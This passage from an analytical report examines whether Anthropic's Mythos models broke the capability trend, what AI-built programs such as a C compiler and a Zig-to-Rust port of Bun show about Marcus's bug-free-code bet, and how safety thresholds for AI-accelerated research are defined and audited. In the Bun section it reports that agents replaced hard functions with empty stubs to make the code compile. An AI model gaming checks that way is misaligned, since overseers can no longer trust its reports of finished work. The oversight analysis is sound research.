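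AI help is the explanation with the most serious consequences, because better models would then help build even better ones faster. Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6 and was five months ahead of trend. If AI help in those two months produced the whole lead, Anthropic must have made seven months of progress in two, which means its research ran roughly three and a half times as fast as before.

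According to Todd, the median Anthropic researcher said in February that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos Preview, the average answer was about four times. Both figures come from informal surveys, and Todd doubts them because an earlier METR study found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI sped up their work. Greenblatt puts the true gain from Mythos Preview at about 1.6 times.

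Even a large gain in productivity speeds up progress much less than proportionally, because researchers still need computing power to try out their ideas. Anthropic estimates that doubling the overall pace would require about ten times the uplift it observed, or roughly 40 times. Greenblatt is less pessimistic and thinks a true fourfold uplift would raise the pace about 1.75 times. If the pace grows as a fixed power of productivity,

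pace = productivity^e,

Anthropic's figures imply that *e* is about 0.19, and Greenblatt's imply about 0.4. The difference matters a great deal for the future, since a productivity gain of less than six times would double the pace on Greenblatt's figures, but it matters little for Mythos Preview. The models available during its development were at most as good as Opus 4.6, and a twofold productivity gain raises the pace by 14% on Anthropic's figures and 32% on Greenblatt's, both far short of three and a half times.

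The AI explanation is more plausible if work on Mythos Preview began long before February, because five extra months of progress spread over a year require a pace only 1.4 times the old one. But faster research should also have lifted Anthropic's other models above the old trend, and Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 all stayed close to it. The gain appeared in only one model at first, which suggests a cause particular to that model, such as its size.

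Anthropic also looked into claims from the first weeks of internal use that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, and in some cases the model had competently carried out an approach a person had specified. Even if fully accurate, the claims couldn't explain Mythos Preview's own abilities, because they concern its work on later models.

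### A single step or a new slope

In the spring, Todd listed what would help to settle the question, including whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. That test is not very decisive, because later models would also be above the old trend line after a one-time jump. The gap would keep growing only if the trend itself had become steeper.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and its *System Card* (2026) gives the model 161.3 points on the company's index. Claude Opus 5 followed in late July with 162.1. For comparison, the table projects forward from Mythos Preview's 158.9 points in April, at the old rate of 13.6 points a year and at twice that rate.

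| | Mythos 5, June | Opus 5, July |
|---|---|---|
| Expected at the old rate | 161.3 | 162.9 |
| Expected at twice the old rate | 163.6 | 167.0 |
| Measured | 161.3 | 162.1 |
| 95% interval | 157.3 to 165.4 | 158.0 to 167.3 |

The measured scores fit a single step followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5, which it placed on the old line shifted upwards by the gain from Mythos Preview. It argued that if that gain had been the start of a compounding acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been further from the old line than its predecessor was. But the intervals are too wide to rule out a doubled rate for either model. Anthropic also recalculates all the scores with each new card, which shifts them slightly. After Opus 5, it called the evidence inconclusive.

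Opus 5 makes it harder to attribute the jump to model size. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the old trend, and Opus 5 was the first Opus model above it, level with Mythos 5. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether it kept the Opus models at about their previous size. If it did, a smaller model caught up with the larger ones within four months, and reaching the higher level no longer required a larger model. The company's internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research showed no break at that point either.

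Security test results through July also look more like a single jump than steady improvement. AISI found Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 similarly capable overall. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, but neither it nor Mythos 5 completed Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview had completed three times. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, equalled or exceeded it.

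The main evidence for a new slope is METR's estimate from the autumn that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A single step would account for much of this. If models are spread evenly over the year to October 2026, a step of 5.8 points in the middle adds 8.7 points a year to the slope of a fitted line, making it 1.6 times as steep as the old trend. That is within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the estimate is consistent with progress being no faster after Mythos Preview than before it.

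## Whole programs written by AI: tasks once thought out of reach

How far Mythos Preview was ahead of trend depended on which tests and which trend the analyst chose. A forecaster can avoid that choice by naming a task that AI would have to perform. Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, did this in 2022 when he challenged Elon Musk to bet on what AI would be able to do in 2029.

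Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) list the bet's tasks, which include cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The programming task is to "reliably construct bug-free code" more than 10,000 lines long from a description in ordinary language or conversations with a non-expert user. Merely combining code from existing libraries doesn't count. Wadhwa thought the bet was fair and matched Marcus's stake.

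### The bet on 2027

The same programming task is one of ten in a bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms, under which Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The list also includes writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, so Brundage could lose even if AI can do the programming task.

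Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, which makes sense for him only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. Both men ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from these odds. Each man will donate his stake to charity whatever happens, and the result determines who chooses the charities.

A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, which the men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can therefore count even if nobody has built a system for it. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not win the bet. The panel may consult anyone it likes and take months to decide.

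These terms include a deadline, a judge and a spending limit, which Shulman's 2021 sign lacked, but they don't define "reliably" or "bug-free". Marcus and Brundage later specified that the AI must succeed on 20 papers out of 20 in the mathematical proofs task, but they set no such number for programming.

The prediction market *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* is based on Marcus's original challenge. Its creator called "bug-free" silly and untestable, so he chose a softer standard and will decide himself whether an AI has met it. In July 2025 traders gave this version an 80% chance of being met by the end of 2029. He is right that testing can't prove a program free of bugs. Passing 770 randomly chosen tests gives 95% confidence only that a program fails on fewer than about 0.4% of similar inputs.

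The standard is even harder to meet in longer programs. If mistakes occur at random, an AI that writes flawless 10,000-line programs 90% of the time must average only about one mistake per 95,000 lines. At that rate, only 35% of its 100,000-line programs would be flawless.

Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of that year's forecasts, judged him correct and added that AI could perhaps do the reading task. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That figure covers all ten tasks and is now old, so it is weak evidence about programming.

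### Two programs far longer than 10,000 lines

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a processor can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Bun runs JavaScript programs, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Carlini and Sumner both work for Anthropic, which makes the models and bought Bun in December 2025.

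| | C compiler | Port of Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Result | About 100,000 lines of Rust | About 780,000 lines of Rust, from 535,496 lines of Zig |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days, 3 to 14 May 2026 |
| Computing cost | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 64 |
| Available for checking | Compiler test suites and GCC, an established compiler | The original code and its full test suite |

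Both cost roughly 20 cents of computing per line, and far less in total than Marcus and Brundage allow for a task.

Carlini gave the agents a goal and a few design decisions. He put most of his effort into their tests and working environment. A simple loop started a new session whenever an agent finished one, and each agent reserved a task so that no other agent would take it. He found test suites and wrote new tests when he noticed a recurring mistake. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes.

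The agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, each could work on a different failing test, but the kernel was one huge task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while the new compiler handled the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the agents gave more of the files back to GCC to narrow down the fault. This let each agent look for a different bug.

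The finished compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processors, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library, so the compiler meets Marcus's rule against gluing libraries together. But it has bugs, and the agents had much more to work from than a plain-language description.

Carlini himself lists the compiler's faults. It needs GCC for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the code it generates for that step takes up over 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of compilation, were still buggy. The programs it produces with every optimisation switched on are less efficient than those GCC produces with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but did not fully succeed.

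The compiler's source code is public, so other people can check it. The blogger Simon Willison relays a review by Chris Lattner, who created Clang, another C compiler. Lattner was generally impressed and compared it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might build.

Carlini wrote that he hadn't expected this to be close to possible so early in 2026. He had set the same project for the whole Claude 4 series, so his earlier attempts roughly show the trend. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. About three months later, Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. These results show the order of improvement but not its size, so the last step can't be converted into years of progress.

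### A translation with a million checks

Sumner began the Bun project with about three hours of discussion with Claude on how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. He then tried the translation procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the first agent's reasoning, so they wouldn't simply accept it.

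The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that this first translation took two days and that none of the code worked at that point. The agents spent most of the remaining time on about 16,000 compiler errors and then on failing tests. When Sumner asked them to make everything compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones, and he had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop this. He monitored the process for most of the 11 days and corrected the instructions rather than the code.

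The project depended on Bun's existing tests. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so the same tests could check both the old version and the new one. The tests make nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux. Sumner merged the new code after confirming that every test had passed on all six platforms and that none had been skipped.

Even so, users and developers have found 19 regressions, things that worked before the port and failed after it. Sumner says that all 19 are fixed. In one case, the agents translated a check almost word for word, but Rust removes that kind of check from the version that users get. The check also contained code that a feature needed, so the feature worked in the developers' version but broke in the public one. In another case, an agent left in a placeholder that cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272,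 which was too few for some real projects.

Nineteen regressions in 780,000 lines is about one per 41,000 lines. At that rate, a 10,000-line program would have a 78% chance of containing none. This overstates the AI's chance of succeeding at Marcus's task, because the nineteen include only faults that people found within about two months and the agents could copy a working original. However, Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

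Claude did much of the checking, including 11 rounds of security review. Some outside evidence comes from the software company Prisma, which tested the port on memory leaks and connection failures it had met before. A Prisma engineer quoted by Sumner said the port handled them perfectly. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the port since 17 June. Willison (2026) examined his installed copy and found a version number that Bun hadn't yet released, which supports the claim that Anthropic shipped the port but doesn't show how good the code is.

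The port is more than fifty times as long as Marcus's task requires, but it is weaker evidence about that task than the compiler is. The old code already specified what Bun should do, so the agents didn't have to work it out.

### Rebuilding a program without its code

Two benchmarks from 2026 remove that help. In both, the model can run an existing program and read its documentation but can't see the source code. It must write a new program that behaves identically. This makes "bug-free" testable, since a computer can compare the two programs' outputs. It also changes the task, because a perfect copy has to reproduce the original's oddities.

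*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can rebuild 200 existing programs, from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and the video software FFmpeg. Agents may run the original program with any input but may not analyse its compiled code or use that code in their solution, according to the instructions reproduced in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026). The benchmark has 248,853 hidden tests, with a median of 770 per program (*SpecFirst*, 2026). In May, Yang and colleagues reported that none of nine models had fully rebuilt any of the programs. The best model passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of them.

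MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, has 25 target programs. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in June, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*.

Scores of 0% and 56% on such similar tasks, within about a month, show how much results depend on the test conditions. Both benchmarks require a model to pass every test, but MirrorCode gives agents some of the tests in advance and a tool for running them, whereas ProgramBench hides them all. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* also stresses that its tasks contain enough information to be feasible, and that many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 of computing for work that would take a person weeks.

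As with the fifty-step programs described earlier, an all-or-nothing rule turns a small difference in reliability into a large difference in score. A program that has a 99% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests would pass them all about once in 2,300 attempts. If the chance per test were 99.9%, it would pass them all 46% of the time.

The MirrorCode result closest to Marcus's task is Opus 4.7's version of gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines. The model spent 14 hours and $251 on work that Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rarely used command for dates. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect but doesn't count it as solved, and it would also fail Marcus's task as he worded it.

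The models had probably seen many of the original programs in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that models rebuilt some programs with no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild others despite signs of it. It concludes that memorisation may have helped but doesn't explain most of the results.

Epoch AI warns against comparing scores on MirrorCode's current leaderboard with those in the original paper, because the leaderboard leaves out the small programs and raises the usual limit from 1 billion tokens to 10 billion.

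### Why a first success is weak evidence

How soon an AI first does something depends on how many people try to get it to. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing some project on each attempt. If five teams each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%. If fifty try, it is 92%. The milestone would arrive sooner as more people used AI, even if the models never improved.

People also choose which projects to attempt and which results to publish. Carlini designed his experiment to find what models can "just barely achieve", and Sumner chose a program with an unusually thorough set of tests. Both choices were reasonable, but we can't infer from either project how often AI would succeed on a program that someone else picked.

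Human help is also easy to overlook. A headline about AI writing a compiler leaves out Carlini's tests and his idea for using GCC. Anthropic similarly found that some of Mythos Preview's supposed research contributions followed an approach that a person had specified.

Repeated trials guard against luck. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Three successes in three attempts rule out rates below 37%, and 20 in 20 rule out rates below 86%. The rule Marcus and Brundage adopted for proofs is therefore a demanding test of reliability, and they could apply it to programming by having the judges write 20 specifications. MirrorCode runs each task three times and reports the average success rate, so one lucky run can't make a model look reliable.

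The rest requires outside judges, who can choose tasks after the developer has finalised the model. This prevents the developer from picking tasks that suit the model and reduces the chance that the model has seen the answers. Judges can also require a record of failed attempts and of every human intervention. MirrorCode automates part of this. It keeps three programs private and tests the AI's code in a separate environment without the original program, so a solution that secretly runs the original will fail.

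### More code, but not as much more software

If AI can write whole programs, people should be producing more software. At one firm, pull requests (proposed code changes) reached 2.09 times their baseline. But a pull request can be anything from a spelling correction to a new feature, so doubling their number doesn't necessarily double the amount of useful work.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Taken at face value, these figures mean that each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity as before.

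The Bun port shows that the amount of code written can be a poor measure of what a project delivers. The port added over a million lines in 11 days, though its purpose was to keep the program's behaviour the same and make it more stable. The first translation took two days, and getting it to work took most of the rest. When Sumner wrote about it eight weeks after the merge, the new version was still available only as a preview. Faster coding does little to shorten such testing, or the time people need to decide what to build.

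The number of lines of code is an even worse measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* judged this prediction false "in the relevant sense" and rejected line counts as a way to settle the question.

A sudden gain in programming ability could therefore appear in release figures only as a gradual rise, perhaps much later. Weak growth in releases is poor evidence against a jump in what models can do, though it is better evidence that any such jump has not yet changed much for people who use software.

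### What remains out of reach

In June, no model could yet complete the largest programs in MirrorCode, according to The Decoder, although one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The failures on ProgramBench date from May. Both sets of results predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they may no longer hold.

Newer models still have trouble extending a program repeatedly without making it worse. SlopCodeBench tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra solved 16.3% of the stages under the strictest scoring rule, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 14.3%. All three scored far higher on core functions, at about 69 to 74%. Carlini saw the same weakness in his compiler, where fixes and new features often broke what already worked.

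Lattner's doubts are about design. In Willison's summary of the review, AI automates software implementation, which makes judgement, clear abstraction and long-term care of the code more important. In a related finding, Yang and colleagues observed that models planning a whole program themselves tended to put everything into a single file, very unlike how people had organised the originals.

Marcus's alternative condition, that the program be built through conversation with a non-expert, has been tested even less. Carlini and Sumner are both expert programmers who knew what a correct result looked like and how to check for it. A shopkeeper who asks for a stock-control system has no reference program or test suite, and may discover what she wants only after seeing a version that gets it wrong.

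## Faster AI research: thresholds written before they are reached

Much of building an AI model is programming, so an AI that programs well can help build its successor. Taken far enough, this leads to recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

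Forecasters now watch for the point at which AI speeds up human researchers, which may come long before AI can do research alone. Each better model would then arrive a little sooner. AI Impacts pointed out that such a feedback loop would change the slope of progress rather than cause a jump. Several companies defined this milestone in their safety policies before anyone had reached it, so outsiders can compare the definitions with what later happened.

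### What each definition requires

The forecasting group AI Futures watches for an automated coder, an AI system that could take over an AI laboratory's programming work. This milestone is defined by ability, so a laboratory could reach it without its research speeding up much, if programming wasn't what held the research back. The safety policies of the three largest developers mostly concern the pace of progress instead.

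The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. One way a model can reach Critical is by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, shortened to four weeks.

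*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares this wording with the policies of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's level applies to a model that people have used to accelerate AI development, resulting in progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but it does not specify a number.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version of Anthropic's threshold in force since July 2026. The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the doubling is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

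| | Pace required | Compared with | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | 5 times | 2024 | Several months |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Not stated |
| Anthropic | 2 times, observed or expected | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Long enough to measure or forecast a yearly rate |

Anthropic explained in an earlier version that doubling the pace of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, their combined effect equals a ninefold increase in compute. A company that doubled its pace would therefore gain a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity is a much weaker condition, because progress also depends on computing power and other inputs.

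Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has crossed its own threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that developers often rely on private tests. They also worry that if one company adopts a weak or unverifiable threshold, its competitors will feel pressure to match it.

### A common threshold in three steps

Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a minimum threshold that all three companies could accept. A model would cross it by making AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

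They took these numbers from OpenAI's Critical level, reading "several months" as three. They argue that Anthropic's threshold amounts to the same quantity of extra progress:

extra progress = (pace as a multiple of trend − 1) × time.

Doubling the pace of progress for a year gives (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of extra progress, and a fivefold pace for three months gives (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months. OpenAI's version was chosen as the common minimum because it takes more advanced AI to reach. A company that has promised to act at a lower level should not object to acting at this one.

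The procedure has three steps:

1. Measure progress. Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks to it as the old ones become too easy. They considered METR's time horizon, but by May 2026 too few of its tasks were still beyond the best models.
2. Fix the baseline. They fit a line to one company's past scores over a set period, such as 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. The period must not move. If analysts kept updating the baseline, it would rise along with any steady acceleration, and the test might never find a break.
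3. Test for a break. They divide the gain since the company's earlier leading model by the time between the two releases, then divide the result by the baseline rate. The threshold is a ratio of at least 5 over at least three months. If a company releases models more often than that, they go back to a model at least three months older.

They tried the test on Claude Mythos Preview, using approximate scores read off a chart in Anthropic's system card. Claude Opus 4.6 was too recent for the comparison, so they used Opus 4.5, which had come out 134 days before Mythos Preview. The score had risen from 145 to 161, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's baseline rate, measured between two models from 2024 and early 2025, was 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. Comparing it with Opus 4.6, which breaks the three-month rule, gives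 a ratio of 3.29, which is also below the threshold.

The fivefold standard is very demanding. The public index has recently risen by 15.5 points a year, so a company would have to gain more than 19 points in three months to meet it. That is nearly the full gain from GPT-4 to o3, which took two years.

The claimed equivalence with Anthropic's threshold also fails in an important case. A company that worked at exactly twice its old pace for ten years would gain ten extra years of progress but never cross the common threshold, because its ratio would stay at 2. It would cross Anthropic's threshold in the first year. The proposal could cover both cases if it counted extra progress directly and set the limit at 12 months.

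Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures past progress. A model can be scored only after it is built, so the score reflects research done without that model's help. By the time the test shows a fivefold pace, the company has a better research assistant than the one it used to reach that pace, and its pace has probably risen again. They accept this delay because it makes the threshold conservative, and so easier for all companies to agree to. But it also means the test can't warn of an acceleration before it happens.

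A company could also avoid the threshold by delaying a release, since the same gain over six months is half as fast as over three. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, and suggest that outside auditors may be needed to establish that date.

The test also can't identify why progress sped up, because the ratio would also rise if a company bought far more compute. They suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks rose too, and whether compute or other inputs jumped. They add that faster progress may justify extra precautions whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for every other risk from AI.

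### How soon a doubling would be visible

Such a threshold is useful only if people can detect the change in pace soon after it starts. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, tested this with simulated AI models whose capabilities suddenly begin to improve faster, while new benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. They generated benchmark scores with random errors and tried to recover the acceleration from the scores alone. They fitted two connected lines to the leading models and counted an acceleration as detected once the later line was steep enough compared with the earlier one.

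With a moderate amount of error in the scores, the researchers detected a twofold acceleration two to three months after it began. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, since a fourfold one took only slightly less time to detect. The quality of the scores mattered most, and random errors eight times as large made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

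The best way to get an earlier warning is therefore to measure more precisely, for example by testing all models with the same harness and repeating the tests. The result about the share of models is less encouraging, because AI research may well speed up at one company before it does at others.

The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the errors and the period covered. If someone believes there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled its pace, an alarm should raise that probability only to about 40%, even if the method always detects a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence must then confirm.

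The method found the April 2024 break when applied to real scores up to 2025. The slope was 1.95 times as steep after the break, just short of the twofold change the method was meant to detect. The best-supported cause of that acceleration is reasoning training, not AI doing research. Anyone relying only on pace would therefore have come close to declaring AI research automated two years too early.

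The estimate of two to three months also assumes that the public sees the models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November. An analyst relying only on public scores would have missed all three.

### How much of the research AI already does

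The other way to detect the milestone is to look at the research itself. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Code is only one part of research, so this increase does not necessarily mean that research has doubled in speed.

Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the eightfold figure implies a much smaller gain in research. The simplest version of the argument assumes that each result takes a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them. If researchers used to spend half their time on the other work, even instant coding could only double the number of results and the amount of code. Code output could rise eightfold only if the other work had taken at most an eighth of their time.

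It almost certainly took more than that, so researchers must now be using more code for each result. One explanation is that they test more ideas because testing has become easier, but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa presents the model and its conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with him.

Anthropic has observed such a bottleneck. Its employees can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slower parts dominate.

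Scores on benchmarks of research skill have also risen quickly. In one benchmark, an AI system has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic reports that scores rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is among the most clearly specified tasks in research, since somebody has already chosen the question and found an answer.

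Todd reports a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four others thought there was an even chance it could after three months of work on its harness. Nobody had thought this possible with Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure, its estimate of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Anthropic therefore relies on AI judgement both in the research and in estimating who led it.

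In a forecast that Zvi quotes, Todd extended these data and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such a forecast depends heavily on the assumed curve. The share would pass 50% in February 2027 if it grew by the same number of points every month, but as early as October 2026 if it followed the S-shaped curve typical of benchmark scores.

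### What METR found inside Anthropic

None of these measures shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR tried to find out during its eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. It saw scores for unreleased models and records of how efficient the company's training methods had become, its compute use and its spending on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 staff.

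METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind on which reinforcement learning works best.

Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI were the main public evidence for this figure. They aren't conclusive on their own, because a one-time jump at Mythos Preview would produce much of the same steepening. METR's judgement also rests on evidence that Anthropic didn't allow it to publish.

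When METR considered the cause of the acceleration, it was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research, an estimate that Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

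Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. This was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people tend to overestimate such gains.

We can still check whether a twelvefold productivity gain fits a doubled pace. Anthropic's earlier figures on how productivity affects progress imply that such a gain would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt's less pessimistic estimate implies 2.7 times, and METR's figure is between the two. If the true gain were only fourfold, Anthropic's figures would imply 1.3 times and Greenblatt's 1.75, so AI could account for most of a doubling on Greenblatt's figures but not on Anthropic's.

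Most of the help came from AI systems assisting people rather than doing research alone, though METR saw signs that independent contributions would soon matter more. A large acceleration therefore does not require an automated coder or an automated researcher. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and according to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Sceptics who changed their minds after seeing the data are more persuasive than people who predicted the result.

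Readers still have to take a great deal on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. METR adds that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about what it meant.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to tell exactly how much AI was contributing. His reason for secrecy is plausible, but the redactions mean that only people chosen by the company can see the strongest evidence about this milestone.

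### Whether Anthropic crossed its own line

Anthropic's public position changed within a few months in 2026, while outside reviewers disputed parts of it.

| Date | Source | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 5 | Threshold not crossed |
| August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | AI makes research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 22 September | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 5.5 | No sustained twofold acceleration due to AI |
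| Early November | Anthropic's share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Pace about doubled by October |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | Threshold met, on the basis of expected future models |

METR (2026) had already found in the spring that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small, and the survey's questions were too coarse to reveal much about the level of risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI could do all of it.

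Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report, which METR read, put the central estimate of acceleration just below two, closer to the threshold than the public could tell. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the acceleration might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

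It is less clear whether METR's findings contradict the assessment of Opus 5.5. In that model's system card, Anthropic described it as far from able to replace the company's researchers and found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. According to Zvi, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. METR's findings cover a later date and stronger models, the last of which finished training in September or October. METR's uncertainty is also wide enough that 1.5 and 2 are compatible.

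Whether the threshold has been reached also depends on how its wording is read. Suppose the pace of progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone has then raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. That falls short if AI must double the pace by itself, as the phrase in the Opus 5.5 card could be read to require. It is enough under the April 2026 version of the policy, which requires only that the doubling be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation.

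Cotra read the July version in the more inclusive way and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

The choice of baseline could also change the answer. METR compared the new pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already fast. The rate of progress on Epoch AI's index had nearly doubled from its pre-2024 level before AI did much research. Anthropic's July policy excludes that earlier speedup because it uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much as its baseline, but analysts must still agree on when AI's contribution became large.

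Four days after Cotra's post, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. He points out that the declaration is consistent with the Mythos 5.2 assessment of the day before, because the assessment was about a single model and the declaration was about where the company's research is heading.

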